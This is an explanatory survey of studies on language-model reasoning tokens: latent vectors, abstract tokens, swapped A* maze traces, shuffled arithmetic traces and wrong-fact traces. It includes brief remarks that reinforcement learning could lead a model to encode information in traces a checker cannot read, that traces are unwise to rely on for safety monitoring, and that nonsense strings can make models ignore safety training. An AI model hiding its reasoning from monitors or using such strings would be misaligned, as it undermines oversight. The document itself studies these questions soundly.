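Tokens that vary with the problem should be easier to learn from, because the network can use them to store a result. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) went furthest from ordinary text. For part of the reasoning, its method, Coconut (chain of continuous thought), feeds the last layer's output vector back into the network at the next position, in place of a token's embedding. Like a written token, this vector adds serial depth, but it can hold far more information.

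Language models aren't normally trained on vectors that don't correspond to words, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. Training began with ordinary written reasoning. One or more vectors then replaced the first written step, then the first two steps, and so on. At each stage, the model was trained only to predict the remaining text. The vectors didn't have to reproduce the deleted steps, so in principle the model could find a more useful representation than the original words.

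Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, using logic puzzles called ProsQA. Each puzzle gives statements that link concepts, and the model has to find a chain of links from one concept to another. After training on written traces, the model often invented links or followed a real chain to the wrong concept. Coconut was more accurate, and its accuracy rose as vectors replaced more of the steps. Hao and colleagues attribute this to how the model searches for a chain. A written step commits the model to one link, but a vector can represent several possible links at once, so the model can choose between them later.

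They claim this advantage over written traces only for certain logic problems that need a lot of search. On GSM8K, they claim only that the vectors raised accuracy, as written steps do, and that the method offered a good trade-off between accuracy and length.

Coconut's later record is mixed. In *Token Assorted* (2025), Su, Zhu and colleagues wrote that neither Coconut nor pause tokens had performed well in models of modern size on realistic data. Two of them had also worked on Coconut, which gives the criticism some weight. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced Coconut and CODI, a related method in which a model learns to match the internal vectors of a teacher that writes out its trace. It used GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct to study the causal structure of the vector steps. Coconut can therefore run on newer models, but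 this doesn't show that it outperforms written traces on them.

### Codes for pieces of text

Su and colleagues kept using tokens but replaced the text at the start of each reasoning trace with codes. They first trained a separate network to compress every 16 text tokens into one of 1,024 codes, while a decoder learned to reconstruct the text from the codes and the question. They then fine-tuned language models on the mixed traces. The codes replaced up to the first 256 tokens of a trace, and sometimes none, with the number chosen at random for each example. They found that this random mixing worked better than introducing the codes gradually and needed only one stage of training.

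The reported improvements over the baselines were 4.2% on the MATH benchmark with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 4.1% on GSM8K with a 3-billion one, and 13.3% on a set of Chinese college entrance problems with an 8-billion one. That last set has only 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to four more correct answers. The traces became only 17% shorter on average, even though the code replaces 16 tokens with one, because most of each trace was still ordinary text.

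People cannot read these codes directly, but the decoder can turn them back into approximate text that preserves much of the content of the model's reasoning.

### A vocabulary with no words

Ramji and colleagues' method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, has no such decoder. They added 64 new tokens to the vocabulary with random embeddings, so at first the tokens had no meaning for people or the model. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before it answers.

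Training starts with examples that contain the question, followed by a written trace, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract positions can attend to the written trace but the answer positions can't, so the trace can help the answer only through the abstract positions. In the first round the abstract tokens are random, so the information has to be in the vectors that the network computes at those positions. Next, the model is given only the question, writes its own abstract sequence and trains on that sequence together with the correct answer. Ramji and colleagues alternate these two steps three times, then finish with reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores the answers.

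The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and GPQA-Diamond questions cover graduate-level science. The token counts are averages on MATH-500 and include the tokens in the answer.

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | HotpotQA | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 44.9 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | – |
| Questions and answers only | 85.8 | 394 | 51.3 | 39.4 |
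| Written traces, gradually removed | 88.6 | 169 | 52.7 | – |
| Written traces | 89.8 | 1,522 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| Written traces, then reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
| Abstract tokens | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 44.4 |
| Abstract tokens, then reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

After the full training, reasoning with abstract tokens scores within two points of reasoning with written traces on MATH-500 and uses 11.6 times fewer tokens. It scores slightly higher on HotpotQA and slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond. Results for Qwen3-32B are similar, at 94.6% on MATH-500 with abstract tokens and 95.0% with written traces. Reinforcement learning alone, without the earlier stages, left Qwen3-8B at 82.0%, just below its score before training, so the model apparently needed readable traces to learn how to use the abstract tokens.

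It is less clear how much the tokens themselves contribute. Before reinforcement learning, the model with abstract tokens scored 2.2 points higher on MATH-500 than a model trained only on questions and answers, while the model with written traces scored 4.0 points higher. A stronger baseline was trained on written traces whose steps were removed one by one, until it had to answer without any. It scored 88.6%, slightly more than the 88.0% with abstract tokens, but did slightly worse on HotpotQA. Much of the benefit before reinforcement learning could therefore come from training on good traces, whether or not the model can use reasoning tokens afterwards. Reinforcement learning then raised the score with abstract tokens to 90.8%, but Ramji and colleagues did not apply it to either of the baselines without a trace.

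The visible answers can also contain reasoning. On the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the model with abstract tokens scored 24.4% and the one with written traces scored 25.6%. The model with abstract tokens produced 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 were abstract, so it wrote at least 3,300 as ordinary text and probably did much of its reasoning there. Ramji and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, so the comparison is with fairly short written traces, not the long ones these models can produce.

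There is better evidence that the content of the abstract tokens matters to the trained model. Shuffling a row of identical dots would change nothing, but when Ramji and colleagues shuffled the abstract tokens in each sequence, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the untrained model. Shuffling the lines of written traces lowered accuracy somewhat more, by 11 points. The unfamiliarity of the shuffled sequences may explain part of the drop with abstract tokens, but even that would require the model's output to depend on their order. Reinforcement learning also increased the drop, from 4.2 points to 7.8.

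Ramji and colleagues describe the result as a reasoning language, partly because the model came to use a few tokens very often and most rarely, as people do with words. This is weak evidence that the tokens have meaning, since many processes produce skewed frequencies. Nobody has yet worked out what any of the 64 tokens represents.

Another test varied the vocabulary size from one token to 512. With only one token, every abstract sequence repeats the same symbol and can differ between problems only in length, so it is close to filler. Performance improved on all three benchmarks as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off and declined slightly at the largest sizes. On HotpotQA, it improved nearly steadily from one token to 64. Because the training method and maximum length stayed the same, this is the most direct evidence in these experiments that unreadable tokens help more when they can carry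 information.

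## Maze solvers trained on another maze's reasoning

A swapped trace is readable, unlike a sequence of abstract tokens, but it describes a different problem. The best-known experiment with swapped traces uses mazes, because a program can check every step of a written search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mazes whose solutions each came after the written search from a different maze. These models solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the right searches, and sometimes much better. The same five researchers published a revised version under the same title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2026).

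### A search that a program can check

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of which are walls. The model receives a description of the maze with a start and a goal, and has to write a path between them. The path is correct if every step leads to a free neighbouring cell and the last one reaches the goal. It doesn't have to be the shortest.

The traces record A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has found but not yet explored. Each cell has a cost g, the number of steps from the start, and an estimate h, the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls:

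h = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|.

A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest g + h, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

In the written trace, "create" means that a cell joins the list and "close" means that A* explores it. Each word is followed by the cell's coordinates, its g and its h. For a maze with its start at (0, 0), goal at (2, 1) and a wall at (1, 1), the trace could begin "create 0 0 c0 c3, close 0 0 c0 c3, create 1 0 c1 c2, create 0 1 c1 c2, close 1 0 c1 c2" and end with "close 2 1 c3 c0". A correct trace nearly contains the answer, because a reader can start at the goal and work back through neighbouring cells whose g falls by one each time.

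The checker replays the trace against the maze. It rejects the trace if a step is malformed, creates a wall cell or a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't open or doesn't have the lowest g + h. The trace must also reach the goal. One wrong step among hundreds makes the whole trace invalid.

Stechly and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, but started from random weights and cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens. The resulting models have about 380 million parameters and were never trained on ordinary language. The researchers trained the main models on 500,000 mazes, with either the solution alone, the correct A* trace and the solution, or a swapped trace and the solution. To make the swapped set, they shuffled the traces among the mazes but kept each solution with its own maze.

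The experiment swapped traces in the training data, and at test time each model writes its own trace and then a path. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones, which could suggest that someone edited the traces of a finished model. A model trained on swapped traces writes what looks like a search of some other maze. The checker rejected all the traces of the main swapped model. In 59% of them, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, generally because the search began somewhere other than the start. In 31% it was exploring a wall, and the remaining 10% were malformed.

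### Accuracy with correct and swapped traces

The main training set consists of mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops and so only one direct route between any two cells. On new mazes of this kind, the model trained on solutions alone scored 10.0%, the model trained with correct traces 79.9% and the model trained with swapped traces 83.3%. Adding irrelevant traces raised accuracy by 73 points. Their 3.4-point lead over correct traces is too small to mean much, since in the first version of the study, shuffling the traces in a different random order changed the swapped model's accuracy from 51.6% to 41.5%.

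Stechly and colleagues also tested the models out of distribution, on mazes from other generators. Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search (DFS) make loop-free mazes with different typical shapes. The "Drunkard's Walk" makes cave-like mazes with open areas and loops. Searchformer-style mazes have walls scattered at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. They are named after an earlier transformer that Lehnert and colleagues trained on A* traces. The table gives the percentage of correct paths. The rows for Wilson mazes come from the first version of the study, which used a smaller training set.

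| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson, 50,000 | None | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, 50,000 | Correct | 50.1 | 49.7 | 30.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, 50,000 | Swapped | 51.6 | 51.9 | 41.7 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, 500,000 | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, 500,000 | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

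The most striking difference is on Drunkard mazes, where the Searchformer-style model scored 95.4% when trained on swapped traces and 62.1% when trained on correct ones. This probably isn't an accident of one training run, since the scores were 87.8% and 66.3% with different starting weights, and the swapped model scored 92.5% with a different shuffle. But the study reports no solution-only model for this training set, so the improvement from either kind of trace is unknown. These mazes also have loops, which create many acceptable paths and may make the mazes easier for a model that simply writes a path.

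The advantage of swapped traces also depends on the amount of data. In the first version, Stechly and colleagues trained on only 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes. The model trained on correct traces solved 47.0% of new mazes of the same kind, compared with 23.4% for the model trained on swapped traces. The gap was nearly as wide on Wilson mazes, at 28.5% against 6.8%, but the swapped model still led on DFS and Drunkard mazes. A model that can't get the route from its trace has to learn another way to find it, which may take more examples.

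The models trained on correct traces often produced valid traces themselves. When the larger Searchformer-style model found a correct path, the trace before it was valid 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the type of maze. For the smaller Wilson model, the figure was 95.2% on Wilson mazes but only 4.0% on Drunkard mazes. Stechly and colleagues stress the exceptions and call the connection between valid traces and correct paths loose. They found similar exceptions in Lehnert and colleagues' own models, which have 15 to 175 million parameters.

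The paper's breakdown of errors suggests a closer connection between trace and path than "loose" implies. For the main Wilson model, 42.6% of responses had no error, and in another 8.2% the trace broke no rule but the path didn't follow from it. So when the trace was valid, the path followed from it about 84% of the time. In the other 16%, the trace clearly did not account for the answer.

### Mixed traces and reinforcement learning

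If the training data contains both correct and swapped traces, accuracy is lower than with either kind alone. Accuracy forms a U when plotted against the share of swapped traces. Kambhampati and colleagues, whose position paper draws heavily on the maze study, suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, whether or not the pattern makes sense. Mixed data is harder because the path sometimes follows from the trace and the trace is sometimes useless, so the model has to learn two ways of finding a path and when to use each.

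Stechly and colleagues then continued training the mixed models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average for that group. The table shows results on Wilson mazes for models first trained on 50,000 examples. Validity is the share of correct paths that followed a valid trace.

| Share of swapped traces | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
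| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 61.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 91.2 | 30.3 | 13.2 |

Accuracy rose in all three models, and most in the one that had seen the most swapped traces. Validity fell in two of the models but rose in the one trained mostly on correct traces. The same pattern appears on Kruskal and DFS mazes. This may be because reinforcement learning made two of these models more consistent by favouring whichever kind of trace they already produced more often, which would fit Kambhampati and colleagues' suggestion.

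In the abstract of the journal version, Valmeekam and colleagues write that reinforcement learning raised accuracy without improving the validity of the traces. The detailed results are a little more mixed. Among the Wilson model's error-free responses, the share with correct traces rose from 42.6% to 47.8%, while for the Searchformer-style model it fell from 39.7% to 32.8%. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably improve the traces, even when it makes the answers much better.

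A trace that fails the check could still contain useful information, especially after reinforcement learning. Imitating traces that are unrelated to their mazes doesn't train a model to put information about the maze into its own trace. Rewarding correct paths can train it to do so, because a trace that helps the model find the path makes a reward more likely. If a trace encoded the route in a format the checker couldn't read, the checker would reject it just as it would reject noise.

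### Long traces for easy mazes

In the maze models, trace length can appear to follow problem difficulty on familiar mazes, but Kambhampati and colleagues report that this relationship does not hold on unfamiliar ones. Developers often interpret longer traces as a sign that a model is working harder on a difficult problem, yet a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls between the start and the goal, which A* solves with very little work. The model failed on these problems, and in many cases it filled its whole context window, the maximum amount of text it can process.

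This is good evidence against using trace length as a general measure of effort, but weaker evidence about familiar problems. An empty grid looks nothing like the training data, so the model may have just continued to write the kind of trace it knew.

### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

Stechly and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens can improve a model's answers without describing a procedure that leads to them. They speculate that the tokens act as a "prompt augmentation", an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. If T is the task and PA the added text, the requirement is only that

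P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T)),

where LLM(x) is the model's output for input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Training teaches the model to produce a suitable PA for each task. Nothing in the formula requires PA to be readable. As support, they cite attacks that use strings of nonsense characters to make a model ignore its safety training.

The formula restates that the tokens help without explaining how. The inequality would hold whether PA carried results, provided positions for computation or acted as a cue. The comparison with nonsense attacks fits a cue best, but a cue is less plausible here than in a general language model, which can respond in many ways. The maze models learned only to write searches and paths for mazes, so a cue had little else to steer them away from.

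Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he calls his working hypothesis "approximate retrieval". It holds that a reasoning model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that its intermediate tokens make it more likely to produce text like the solutions it saw in training. He compared these tokens to mumbling to jog one's memory, where related words may help but the exact words hardly matter. He doesn't regard the question as settled. The researchers Quanta interviewed also agreed that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

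In a position paper that goes beyond mazes, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that words like "thinking" make people trust answers for bad reasons and lead researchers to study the wrong things, such as how often "aha" appears in a trace. In one study they cite, people who couldn't check a model's answer themselves were more likely to accept it if they saw the model's trace or a summary of it, even when the answer was wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking solutions with independent verifiers, and consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring.

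The paper's central claim is more limited than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces may sometimes have a meaning people can interpret, but say that traces need not have one and that users can't count on it. They exclude calls to outside tools, which the tool must be able to interpret. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model.

The maze study shows that a model can reach high accuracy while writing traces that are wrong for the problem, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a trace is valid. But the study doesn't show that models trained on correct traces ignore them. The swapped model was trained on half a million examples whose traces had nothing to do with the answers, so it had to learn another method. A model trained on correct traces could depend on them heavily and still have similar accuracy.

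Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer that improved after its developers removed steps from the A* traces. They count this as an example of success with incorrect traces. A shortened trace is no longer a correct record of an A* search, but its remaining steps are about the right maze and can still help the model find the path.

They also write that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the answer, except that the tokens change the probabilities of what follows. But theoretical results on serial depth show one relevant connection, which is that only tokens that depend on the problem can add depth. Swapped traces can't add it, so their success in mazes must come from something else.

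### Other explanations for the improvement

Much of the 73-point gain may come from a weak baseline. The appendix lists a single set of training settings for all the small models, so the solution-only model apparently wasn't tuned separately. It also had far fewer tokens to learn from. A search that creates and closes 200 cells takes about 2,000 tokens, while a path takes a small fraction of that. Results in this setting depend strongly on training. With 500,000 Wilson mazes, the model with correct traces scored 31.9% in the first version of the study and 79.9% in the journal version, where it was trained for 250,000 steps instead of 200,000.

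The best evidence on this point is in the appendix to the journal version, where Stechly and colleagues report fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a much larger, pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the traces written in English sentences.

| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
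| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

When Stechly and colleagues trained Qwen on swapped traces, it scored about the same as the solution-only model on three types of loop-free maze and 23 points lower on Drunkard mazes. Compared with solution-only training, correct traces raised the score by 21 points on DFS mazes, where there was room to improve, but lowered it by 8 on Drunkard mazes. So irrelevant traces had no clear benefit in this model, while relevant ones sometimes had a large one. The researchers point out that swapped traces greatly improve on the original model, and they suggest that their findings extend to pretrained models, but the original model had no training on these mazes. They also note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format. That could explain the high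 baseline, but it wouldn't show that swapped traces helped more than training on solutions alone.

The first version also included Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Models trained on solutions alone scored 18.1%, those trained on correct traces 1.1%, and those trained on swapped traces 2.3%. Stechly and colleagues take the last two figures as further evidence that correct traces are no better than swapped ones. But both kinds of trace lowered the score, so these results don't show whether a trace must be correct to help.

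Swapped traces could also help during training without being useful when the model answers. They still show which cells are neighbours, how distance from the start grows along a route and what a search looks like. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) gives this idea some support. Its transformers were better at finding shortest paths in larger mazes if they had also learned, as a separate task, to write out a depth-first search. Unrelated extra tasks didn't help, although they used arithmetic and strings instead of mazes. A similar test of the swapped-trace result would train a model on other mazes' searches as a separate task, then have it write the path without writing a search first.

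Training on solutions alone can fail for reasons unrelated to a lack of reasoning tokens. In *Lost in the Grid* (2026), a model that sees puzzles as images scored 11.1% on mazes after training on solutions, slightly below its original 13.8%. Training it on questions about what was on the board raised its score to 67.1%, with the amount of data and the trained parts of the model kept the same. The small maze models read text, so they don't have the same difficulty with images, but training them only on solutions may have left some other basic skill undeveloped.

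Another possibility is that swapped traces work as filler. They give the network thousands of extra positions, and it can attend to the maze description from each one. Because the traces name cells on the same grid, they might also provide labelled places to store information about those cells. Earlier experiments give mixed support for this. Some small models learned to use filler, but they had either step-by-step targets for parallel work, which swapped traces don't supply, or pretraining on ordinary text with pauses, which the maze models never had.

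Training a model with the same number of identical dots would help separate these explanations, but neither the paper nor its appendices include this control. If dots worked as well as swapped traces, the extra positions would probably be responsible. If they didn't, the varied content of the swapped traces would have to matter, perhaps through what it teaches during training.

Even a model trained only on solutions can compute step by step while writing its answer, because each move in the path becomes input for the next. At a fork it still has to choose the right branch in advance, but it never has to hold the whole route in a single forward pass. Swapped traces may therefore do little harm in mazes, since the model can do its serial computation afterwards, in the path. Short answers leave fewer steps for this computation, and in school arithmetic *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026)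 finds that accuracy with swapped traces falls sharply behind accuracy with correct traces as the number of operations grows.

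## Arithmetic and question-answering models trained on damaged reasoning

In school arithmetic, models trained on reasoning traces swapped in from other problems did worse than models trained without traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, report this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. On problems like those in training, the models trained without traces answered 87.6% correctly, and those trained on swapped traces answered 81.7% correctly. In the maze study, swapped traces had helped: the main models scored 10.0% with no traces, 79.9% with correct traces and 83.3% with swapped ones.

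### Word problems with a known dependency graph

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye and colleagues built to study how models learn to reason in several steps. Each problem lists facts in random order and ends with a question about one quantity. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs there are in a salt marsh.

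All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. A correct trace has one step per quantity.

| Quantity | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

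The problem gives no value or formula for the last two quantities, so the solver has to work out how to calculate them. The walruses are a distraction. The generator stores a dependency graph, which records the inputs to each quantity, and measures difficulty by the number of operations, here five.

A program uses the graph to check the traces that models write. Every step must use exactly the right inputs, all already defined, and get the arithmetic right. The last step must define the quantity in the question. The step m = A + w would fail, even though A and Q are both 21, because A is the number of manatees, not glands. The program doesn't check which operation combines the inputs, so a trace can occasionally pass and still end in a wrong answer.

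Puduppully and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with 124 million parameters from random weights, each on about 51 million newly generated problems with at most 15 operations. The models differed only in the trace between problem and answer. The researchers tested each model on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including problems with 20 to 23 operations, more than any training problem had. A model that always answers zero would score about 15%, because a single zero makes every product that depends on it zero.

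### Accuracy with shuffled and swapped traces

To make shuffled traces, the researchers took the first 10% to 100% of the sentences in each trace, put all their tokens in random order, and left the remaining sentences intact. Because the shuffling always stopped at the end of a sentence, the 10% version shuffled 21% of the tokens. Swapped traces came from other problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

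| Training trace | 1–15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| First 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
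| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model scored 81.7% without ever writing a relevant trace, but almost half of the problems in that column have four operations or fewer. A network this size can solve those without writing anything down, and the no-trace model got every one of them right. The swapped traces did the most harm on problems of medium difficulty. Accuracy on eight-operation problems was 66.4% with swapped traces and 84.6% with none, and on ten-operation problems it was 36.6% and 58.2%. Beyond the training range, both models scored little better than one that always answers zero.

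Two of the swapped model's outputs suggest why its traces didn't help. For one problem about fish bones and another about lizards in a zoo, the model wrote nearly the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the right answer each time. In its training data, the problem didn't predict the trace that followed, so the model wasn't taught to vary its trace with the problem. Such repetitive text is close to filler, which offers extra positions for computation, but the model apparently gained nothing from them. It also had to devote part of its training to predicting irrelevant text, which may explain why it did worse than the no-trace model.

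### How a partly scrambled trace can help

With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% with no trace. None of its traces passed the checker. In the manatee problem, this much shuffling would scramble the first two steps and leave the last three unchanged. The scrambled steps would still contain the names, the letters and the values 18 and 21.

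The model seems to use these values. In one problem about supermarkets, its first readable step used B = 13 and a later one used K = 22. Both values were correct, though only the jumble had introduced those letters. In another problem, the first readable step used 5 where the correct value was 19. All the later arithmetic was right, but because of that mistake the model answered 19 instead of 10. The answer therefore depended on the readable steps, which in turn depended on values the model carried over from the jumble.

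The network may also have calculated some of these values without help from the jumble. In a 15-operation problem, the first 30% of the trace covers roughly five operations, and the no-trace model solves 98% of five-operation problems. If so, the jumble could mostly just delay the readable part. Puduppully and colleagues did not train a model on traces with the early steps replaced by dots, which would have shown how much the surviving names and values contribute.

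Full shuffling did worse than no trace, even though a fully shuffled trace still contains every intermediate result. The model has to write the trace itself, and in a random order it may have to produce a late result before the earlier results it depends on, which removes the main advantage of writing steps down. Giving the model a finished shuffled trace would be an easier test, because it could read all the results before answering. Part of the drop also came from unfinished outputs. With 75% or more of the sentences shuffled, the models usually never finished their output on problems beyond the training range, which is how they could score below the 15% for always answering zero.

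### Right answers after invalid traces

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid trace. The trace was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces passed every check a reader could make without looking at the problem. Most of the others did not parse, and none contained an arithmetic error.

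The answer may still have depended on the trace. The paper's counts also give the accuracy after each kind of trace.

| Operations | Correct answers after a valid trace | Correct answers after an invalid trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 96% | 32% |
| 23 | 94% | 32% |

At 23 operations, only 42% of the traces were valid, but a valid trace was still a very good sign that the answer was right. Many of the right answers after invalid traces were lucky. In 377 cases at this level, the trace looked fine on its own but a step used the wrong input. In 234 of them, the mistake didn't change the value of that step, and in another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. For example, the model once used the wrong number of cells per heart valve for a cheetah, but the cheetah had no heart valves, so the product was zero. In ordinary arithmetic, fewer of these mistakes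 would cancel out.

Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. A model that reads the wrong quantity and writes down that it did so has faithfully recorded a bad calculation. But their result shows that a right answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder than those in training, even when nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

The exact 31.6% figure may be specific to these models. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions to 23-operation problems had a correct answer and a valid trace, compared with 39.7% for the new model, which was trained with the same recipe. Training the new model for twice as long raised its share only to 41.3%.

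### Steps that are true but unnecessary

Ye and colleagues had also noticed that their models computed only the quantities a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces avoided unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Models therefore learn whether to skip unnecessary steps largely from the traces they imitate.

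The unnecessary steps did not consistently hurt accuracy. With them, the model scored 86.5% on problems with 15 operations, well below the 98.8% with concise traces, but on problems with 23 operations it scored 68.7%, compared with 58.0% with concise traces. The gap at 23 operations is uncertain because two runs with concise traces differed by ten points there, although another run with full traces also did well, at 67.0%. Training on longer traces may have prepared the model for longer problems. The extra steps are correct statements about the right problem, unlike the steps in a swapped trace.

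The researchers also changed the question in some problems and kept the rest of the text. The original model then sometimes carried out steps that only the old question needed. In problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers that included an unnecessary step rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model still usually computed only what the new question required, so the habit learned in training explains only part of its behaviour.

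### Wrong facts in question answering

The arithmetic models were trained only on these puzzles. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, instead took pretrained models and fine-tuned them on damaged traces to answer questions about a passage. In one of their datasets, CoTemp QA, a passage might list a person's jobs with dates, and the question might ask where else that person worked while employed at a certain university. A correct trace names the kind of overlap between the two jobs and quotes the relevant fact, while a wrong trace names a different kind of overlap and quotes a different fact. The final answer in the training data is correct in both cases.

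They also used MARCO, which pairs real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. For each dataset, they fine-tuned models on answers alone, on correct traces with answers, and on wrong traces with answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
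| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Kambhampati and colleagues summarise this study by saying that wrong traces even outperform correct ones. That is true in three of the seven comparisons, and in one of these the difference is three questions out of 376. The larger problem is that training on correct traces clearly beat training on answers alone in only one case, so there is little benefit to explain. These traces contain about 30 to 90 tokens and two simple steps, which a pretrained model can probably do without writing them out.

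The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where training on either kind of trace gave a large improvement over the 3.4% baseline from answer-only training. Llama scored 33.4% with the same answer-only training, so Qwen's low baseline may be due to a failure in that run.

Models trained on wrong traces may also have written traces that were less wrong than intended. By the paper's scoring, they still quoted the right fact for 57% to 75% of CoTemp questions, and on MARCO they found the right passage more often than models trained on correct traces. Either the scoring is too generous or these models often didn't imitate the wrong traces they were trained on. The two smaller models' results fit the paper's claim that wrong traces need not reduce accuracy, but they don't show that a model can do without the relevant fact. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with wrong traces than with either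 alternative.

Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on long traces from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training on these traces gave the highest accuracy on CoTemp QA for every model except Qwen3-8B, and training on the short, rule-based correct traces gave the lowest. A hundred people, each shown only one kind of trace, rated how well the traces helped them understand the model's answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, R1's traces scored 3.3 and the short traces 4.9. Raters also found R1's traces much more tiring to read.

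So the traces people like best aren't necessarily the best for training. But R1's traces do make sense. They go through the dates one by one and check which periods overlap, while the short traces skip these steps. The advantage of R1's traces could easily come from this extra content.

### Random digits and reordered steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried to separate the effect of the reasoning steps' content from the effect of their order. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long mathematics solutions generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, then repeated the training with damaged versions. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

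| Training data | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
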